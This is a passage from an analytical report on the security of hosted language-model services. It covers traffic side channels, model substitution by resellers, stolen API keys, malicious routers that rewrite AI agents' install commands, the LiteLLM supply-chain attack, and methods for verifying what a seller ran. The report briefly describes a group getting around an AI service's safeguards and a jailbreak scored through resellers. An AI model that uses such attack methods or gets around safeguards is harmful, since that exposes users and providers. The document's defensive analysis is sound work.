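Weiss and colleagues also set a generous standard for inferring a topic. They used a computed similarity score and counted the attack as a success when it reconstructed a sentence about alcohol and liver function as one about alcohol and sleep patterns. An observer would still have learned that the person was asking about alcohol and health, which may be enough to cause harm.

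#### Whisper Leak

An observer doesn't have to reconstruct any text to learn whether someone discussed a certain subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of packets from 28 hosted models to distinguish questions about whether money laundering is legal from 11,716 unrelated questions. The classifiers also worked well against some providers that sent several tokens at a time.

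The researchers projected their results to a setting where only one conversation in 10,000 is about the target subject. For 17 of the models, the attacker could catch 20% of those conversations with no false alarms. This result is fragile. Judging from the published numbers, each test used only about 2,300 unrelated conversations, and one false alarm among them would have cut the projected precision from 100% to under 5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The study shows convincingly that the traffic reveals the subject, but it can't show that a government could search millions of conversations without accusing many innocent people.

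#### The fixes

Cloudflare responded to the 2024 attack by adding a random amount of padding to each streamed token. After McDonald and Bar Or warned providers in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied.

The fixes weaken the attack but don't stop it. On a scale where 100% is perfect detection, padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9% for one model. Sending five tokens at a time reduced the score from 98.2% to 94.8% for another, although it worked much better for most models. Fake packets had a similar effect and doubled or tripled the traffic. The researchers think padding probably makes the known attack impractical, but it doesn't hide the timing, and a better classifier might need less information.

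The hospital can turn off streaming so that each answer arrives all at once. Patients would hardly notice, because the answers are short. An observer could still see the total length of each answer, and could tell "see a nurse immediately" from "routine" if the first is always longer. To prevent this, the hospital's developers would have to pad every recommendation to the same length.

### What the provider sees and keeps

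Encryption in transit ends at the provider, which needs the prompt unencrypted to run an ordinary model on it. Providers also keep logs to investigate faults and abuse, including distillation campaigns. The intermediary can read and store the hospital's traffic too.

These logs are an attractive target. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database on the open internet with no password, so anyone could have read it without the measurements described above. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat history and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it, but there appears to be no public account of whether anyone else had copied the data.

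A court can also override a provider's promise to delete logs. In 2025 OpenAI normally deleted API data after 30 days. That May, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI said the order stopped applying to new data in late September. The order didn't cover API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI stores no prompts or answers. Such an agreement protects the hospital better than a short retention period, but it needs the provider's approval and leaves less evidence if something goes wrong.

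The hospital already removes names before any text leaves its network, which makes a leaked log less harmful but not anonymous. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which language models accurately inferred people's location and income from ordinary writing.

### Computing on prompts the provider can't read

Confidential computing, which can protect weights from theft, can also hide prompts from the provider's staff, because only an isolated part of the machine decrypts the prompts. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, it slows most language-model queries by less than 7%, according to measurements cited by Zhou and colleagues. The slowdown is close to zero for large models and long texts.

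The customer can't see the machine, so it relies on a procedure called attestation:

1. The machine computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. The chip signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer built in.
3. The hospital's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved version.
4. If both are right, it encrypts the prompt so that only this sealed environment can open it.

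The hospital then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's staff. Attestation proves only which software is running. If that software writes prompts to an ordinary log, the signature will still be valid, so somebody has to inspect the code. For this reason, Apple publishes the software images for its Private Cloud Compute service. Researchers have broken sealed environments through side channels, and the hardware doesn't prevent leaks through packet sizes or through a cache that customers share inside the environment.

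Cryptographic inference removes the need to trust a sealed chip. In one form, the customer splits its data among several computers so that none of them can read it alone. To hide the number 7, for instance, a hospital could send 12, −9 and 4, which add up to 7, to three different companies. Each multiplies its number by 3, and the hospital adds the results to get 36 − 27 + 12 = 21. Additions and multiplications by known numbers are easy this way, but a language model also contains many nonlinear steps, which require the computers to exchange a lot of data.

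Zhou and colleagues report that PUMA, the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights this way, took about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 20-token triage recommendation would take an hour and 40 minutes, which is too long for a patient with chest pain. PUMA's security also depends on the three parties following the protocol and not pooling what they know. The method is far too slow for a chatbot, but it may suit a small model that makes one valuable prediction overnight.

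| Protection | Whom it keeps out | Main cost | Who can switch it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Other customers | Slower first token, by 2% to 39% in one study | The provider; an intermediary's customer can sometimes bring its own key |
| Padding or grouping tokens | Network observers, partly | More traffic or less smooth streaming | The provider; the customer can turn streaming off |
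| Zero data retention | People who get into the logs later | Less evidence after a fault or abuse | The provider, at the customer's request |
| Confidential computing | The provider's staff and intruders | Under 7% for most queries | The provider; the customer can only check the attestation |
| Cryptographic inference | The provider | About five minutes per token at 7 billion weights | The provider, with software on the customer's side |

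Confidential computing looks like the best of these options for medical text, since it keeps the provider's staff from reading the prompts and adds a delay of only 7%. If no provider offers it with an attestation the hospital can check, the hospital could run an open model on its own machines. It would then need to buy hardware and vet the downloaded files, and might have to accept a less capable model.

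## Resellers, stolen keys and substituted models

A customer who rents a hosted model pays for a particular model and number of tokens, and usually can't check either. The hospital buys its model through an intermediary, which could send patients' messages to a smaller model and bill for the large one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, looked for such substitution at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models. They tested 31 endpoints, each one model at one company, and at 11 the answers differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

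### Why a seller would swap the model

A company that serves an open model can save money by compressing it. A Llama model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on one chip. Swapping in the 8-billion-weight version saves even more, because it does about a ninth of the arithmetic for each token.

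Resellers of closed models have a stronger motive to substitute another model. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5 in 2025. A reseller that charges the same price and passes every request to OpenAI earns nothing. If it instead runs a free model with 9 billion weights, at an assumed cost of $0.20 per million tokens, it keeps $9.80 per million.

The hospital can't detect the swap from a single answer, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose the large model rates a certain complaint as urgent 95% of the time and the small one 85% of the time. The large model is only 1.12 times as likely to answer "urgent", so one such answer is almost no evidence of which model gave it. Over 1,000 answers, the hospital would expect about 950 urgent ratings from the large model and 850 from the small one, so it could easily tell them apart.

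### Comparing two collections of answers

Counting urgent ratings works only for questions with a few possible answers. Gao and colleagues wanted a test for free text, where two answers are almost never identical. Their test works as follows:

1. The auditor picks about 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from the reference model, whose identity is certain, and from the seller.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor calculates the share of positions at which both have the same character.
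3. The auditor averages these shares and calculates a distance: similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the seller's answers − 2 × similarity between the two collections.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation about 1,000 times with two collections that both come from the reference model, to see how large the distance gets by chance.
5. If fewer than 5% of the chance distances are as large as the seller's, the auditor concludes that the seller's model gives different answers.

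Suppose the reference answers match one another at 20% of positions, the seller's answers match one another at 22%, and the reference answers match the seller's at 18%. The distance is 0.20 + 0.22 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.06. If the seller ran the reference model, all three shares would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4% against several kinds of compression and a watermark. The test detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

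For the audit, the researchers used a stricter threshold of 1%. They repeated each test ten times and flagged an endpoint only if it failed at least half of them. If all 31 endpoints were honest, testing each one just once at that threshold would produce about 0.3 false alarms on average, so chance can't explain the 11 failures. Perplexity failed on all four Llama models, Amazon on three, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. Azure, Deep Infra, Together and Anyscale passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together. The researchers published their code, so others can repeat the audit, and each test cost at most $0.93.

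### Harmless differences and fraud

An endpoint that fails the test isn't necessarily cheating. Zhou and colleagues define an honest service by two conditions:

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

S is the service that answers prompt x, and M\* is the model in the contract. D measures how far apart their answers are, and ε is the largest difference the contract allows. In the second condition, c is the bill, τ is the number of tokens the service really used, and π is the published price of that many tokens.

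The tolerance ε has to be above zero because chips round numbers differently, and the same chip can give slightly different results depending on how many requests it processes at once. Gao and colleagues' test has no tolerance and checks only whether the two sets of answers come from the same distribution. They therefore let an endpoint pass if it matched Meta's weights at either full precision or 16 bits, the standard at many companies.

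Whether compression below 16 bits is fair depends largely on what the seller told the customer. Compression to 4 bits may be fair if the seller advertises it, but only two of the nine companies disclosed techniques that could change the answers. A failure can also result from a mistake. Perplexity's answers varied less than those from Meta's weights, which a wrong randomness setting could cause without any intent to deceive. Even then, the customer gets a different product. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

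A seller that sends only some requests to a substitute model is harder to catch. If it sends a share λ of them, the average difference between the two collections is λ times what a full swap would produce. The distance in the test is the square of that difference, so it is multiplied by λ². Swapping the model on one request in five would produce only 4% of the distance of a full swap. A seller could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the real model, so the hospital should test with messages that look like its ordinary traffic.

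### Closed models and invisible tokens

Nobody outside the provider has reference weights for a closed model such as GPT or Claude. The hospital might expose a dishonest intermediary by buying a few hundred answers directly from the provider and comparing them with the intermediary's. If it suspects the provider, it can only compare new answers with old ones. This shows that something has changed, but not whether the hospital ever had the model it paid for.

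The test can't show whether a bill is correct. Providers charge for the reasoning tokens a model writes before it answers, even when the customer never sees them. Research that Zhou and colleagues cite found that they often outnumber visible tokens by more than ten to one. Suppose the triage assistant writes 400 hidden tokens and a 20-token recommendation, and the provider bills for 500 hidden tokens. The recommendation is the same either way. At $10 per million tokens, the extra 100 tokens cost the hospital a tenth of a cent, but a provider that did this a billion times would collect an extra $1 million.

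A provider could also count tokens honestly but make the model reason for longer than necessary. This is even harder to call fraud, because some questions do need more reasoning and the customer can't see which ones got it.

### What unofficial resellers deliver

Researchers as well as distillers use the unofficial resellers that the NSA, CISA and FBI call transfer stations. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 have since closed.

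In late 2025, the researchers bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used a fingerprinting method that sends chosen questions to a model and finds the closest match in a library of known models. At 11 endpoints, the closest match was a different model from the one advertised.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
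| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without long reasoning | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A particular dated version of DeepSeek's V3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |

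The first four rows look like cheating, but the last three are puzzling, since a reseller seldom gains by delivering a better model than the customer ordered. The GPT-5 result is also doubtful. On a hard mathematics competition, the two suspect endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5, and a model with 9 billion weights could hardly have come so close. The fingerprinting method always returns the nearest model in its library, so it may have named the wrong substitute. In a trial on six endpoints set up by the researchers, it wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. The audit is therefore good evidence that many of these endpoints did not serve the advertised model, but weaker evidence of which models they served instead.

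The most worrying result was that endpoints that passed the fingerprint test still performed far worse than the official API. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% on questions from US medical licensing exams through Google's own API, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. Cut-off answers or hidden changes to the prompt could also have lowered the scores. The three scores were within a percentage point of one another, so the resellers may have shared a supplier, although the scores can't establish that. A hospital needs to test the service on medical cases with known answers as well as check the model's identity.

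Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no link between a reseller's price and the loss of accuracy, though 24 is a small sample for finding one. Safety researchers who test a model only through a reseller can also conclude that it is safer than it is. One attack that tricks models into answering harmful requests scored 0.90 out of 1 for harmfulness on Google's version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but about 0.67 through the resellers.

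### Stolen keys

Some resellers don't pay for the access they sell. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request, and the provider bills the key's owner for every request that includes it. Developers sometimes publish keys by accident in shared code, and thieves also take them from hacked computers.

In *LLMjacking* (2024), the cloud-security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach hosted models. It calculated that a victim could be charged more than $46,000 a day, the most the account's limits would allow. The figure is plausible for a thief who resells access to many customers. At $10 per million tokens, producing 50,000 tokens a second would add $43,200 a day to the victim's bill.

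In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court over stolen keys, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and called the network Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that the group collected customers' exposed keys, got around the safeguards on its AI services and sold access to others, along with instructions for making harmful material, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The seizure shut down part of the business, but a lawsuit is slower and more expensive than stealing another key.

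The hospital can protect itself more cheaply by keeping keys out of its code, giving each application its own key, replacing keys regularly and setting a spending limit. The resale business above could spend $108,000 over a 60-hour weekend if there were no limit, but it would reach a $2,000 limit in about 67 minutes. The triage assistant would then stop working too. An alert at a few hundred dollars would give staff time to replace the key, and the nurses need a way to work without the assistant in any case.

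### Gateways that attack their users

A gateway, or router, is software that passes requests to several providers. It can read every request and answer, and often holds the keys as well. A dishonest operator can use it to deliver a worse model, but also to alter the commands that many programmers now let AI agents run on their computers. If the model tells the agent to install a harmless package, the router can change the name to that of a malicious one.

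*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports on Liu and colleagues' study of 428 routers. Nine routers (about 2%) inserted malicious commands, and 18 (about 4%) misused credentials that passed through them. Two routers used techniques to evade detection, so the true numbers could be higher.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the part of the router that handles requests inside a sealed hardware environment. The customer's software checks this environment before sending anything. Model providers don't have to change their systems, but the router's operator has to agree, and the least trustworthy operators are the most likely to refuse.

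#### The LiteLLM compromise

Even a gateway run by an honest operator can become dangerous if someone tampers with its software. LiteLLM is a popular free gateway that developers download from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions there. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) links the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP and says the malware stole credentials and tried to spread to other machines.

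The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing releases. The compromised scanner exposed a token for publishing packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) explains that one of the two versions was especially dangerous because installing it was enough to trigger the malware. The other ran the malware only when a program loaded the infected part of LiteLLM.

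The reports disagree about how long the danger lasted. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say the packages were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital (2026) gives a period of about three hours, from 10:39 to 13:38 UTC. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reports more than 40,000 downloads of a compromised version and about 3 million downloads of LiteLLM on a normal day. At that rate, LiteLLM would be downloaded about 83,000 times in 40 minutes and about 375,000 times in three hours. Many users request an older version, so the count is consistent with either period.

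The number of victims is even less certain. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines as victims, but these figures come from an AI-generated summary and need confirmation.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made server package were not affected because it specified exact versions of everything it used, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), a university notice that quotes the company. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM said it had released a clean version on 30 March and added isolated environments and stronger checks to its release process.

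These changes may not have been enough. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers compromised the release process again on 21 October and published another version that stole credentials. This time the malicious release also reached the registry that distributes the server packages. There appears to be no independent confirmation of the second attack. If the account is right, the safest customers were those who waited to upgrade until others had examined the new version, though waiting would also have delayed ordinary security fixes.

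### Making the seller prove what it ran

Gao and colleagues' test infers the model from its answers. Other methods have the seller produce evidence while running the model, which can settle questions that can't be settled from the answers alone.

One method is an activation commitment, a short record of the intermediate numbers, called activations, that a model computes as it writes. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues have the seller save a code made from the largest activations. A checker with the same weights then runs the finished text through the model and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The code is 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and checking is faster than writing the answer because the model can process the finished text all at once. The method can detect a changed model, prompt or numerical precision. But the hospital doesn't have the weights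 of a closed model, so it would need an auditor whom the provider trusts with them.

A seller can use a zero-knowledge proof to avoid sharing its weights. It first publishes a code that fixes the weights without revealing them, and later proves mathematically that an answer came from those weights. zkLLM, a system that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, produces each proof in less than 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights. The proof doesn't show that the weights belong to the advertised model, so somebody still has to check that once.

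The hospital can't wait fifteen minutes for a proof of every triage recommendation, but it could ask for proofs of a random sample afterwards. If the seller cheats on a share f of requests, the chance that n random proofs catch it is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f at 10%, 30 proofs would catch the seller 96% of the time and take up to seven and a half hours of computing. The seller would have to record its answers in a form it can't alter before it learns which ones the hospital will pick.

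CoIn, another system in the review, lets a customer check the number of hidden reasoning tokens against a tamper-evident record and looks for reasoning unrelated to the question. It detected up to 94.7% of the cheating in its tests, but it can't show that the contracted model wrote the tokens.

| Remedy | What it can catch | Cost | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key hygiene and spending limits | Stolen keys and runaway bills | Staff time; service stops at the limit | The customer |
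| Two-sample test | A different model, if the customer has reference answers | Less than $1 per test in 2024 | The customer |
| Activation commitments (TOPLOC) | A changed model, prompt or precision | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus the check | The provider, and a checker with the weights |
| Hidden-token audit (CoIn) | Invented reasoning tokens | Some cheating goes unnoticed | The provider |
| Zero-knowledge proofs (zkLLM) | Answers from other weights | Up to 15 minutes per proof | The provider |
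| Hardware attestation | Unapproved software or weights | Under 7% for most queries | The provider |

Attestation, the procedure used in confidential computing, looks like the most practical way to check a closed model on every request. If several sellers offer an open model, the two-sample test may be enough, because the customer can switch away from a seller that fails it.

### What customers can check alone

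Zhou and colleagues examined how much protection of this kind exists. Their searches produced 2,316 records. After removing duplicates and unsuitable work, they kept 91 studies, then added 29 by following citations and searching for neglected topics. Of the final 120 studies, 52 were about attacks, 18 were measurements or benchmarks, and 50 were about defences. One researcher classified each study by features such as the attacker, the part of the service involved and the security goal, and recorded whether a customer could use each defence without the provider's help. A second researcher independently classified 30 of the studies. Agreement between the two ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was among the lowest on whether customers could use a defence alone.

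Customers could use 20 of the 50 defences on their own, but most of these protect against other users or malicious web pages. Customers could use only six of the 20 defences against the provider or an intermediary. Five of the six disguise or withhold sensitive parts of a prompt, and the sixth, Gao and colleagues' test, checks what the customer received. Only 7 of the 120 studies examined whether a service delivers and bills as promised, while 53 examined whether models obey their rules. Zhou and colleagues had run extra searches for work on dishonest services, so the low number probably reflects a real shortage.

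They also compared seven groups of standards and laws:

- the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of common security risks
- MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques
- guides from the Cloud Security Alliance
- NIST's risk-management framework and its supplement on generative AI
- the international standard ISO/IEC 42001
- the EU AI Act
- China's rules and national standard for generative AI services

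None of them requires that customers be able to verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used. Several cover malicious files from suppliers, and the first three list attacks that run up a customer's bill. They treat the seller as someone who needs protection or supervision, and offer little to a buyer who suspects the seller.

A customer who can prove a substitution may still have a claim for breach of contract, but that is little use against an anonymous reseller. The hospital's intermediary is a company it can sue. Before signing, the hospital could ask for the right to test the service and for a list of the providers that handle its requests. If it used its own provider key, it could compare the intermediary's records with the provider's bill. Using its own key can also keep its cached prompts separate, but the intermediary could steal the key.
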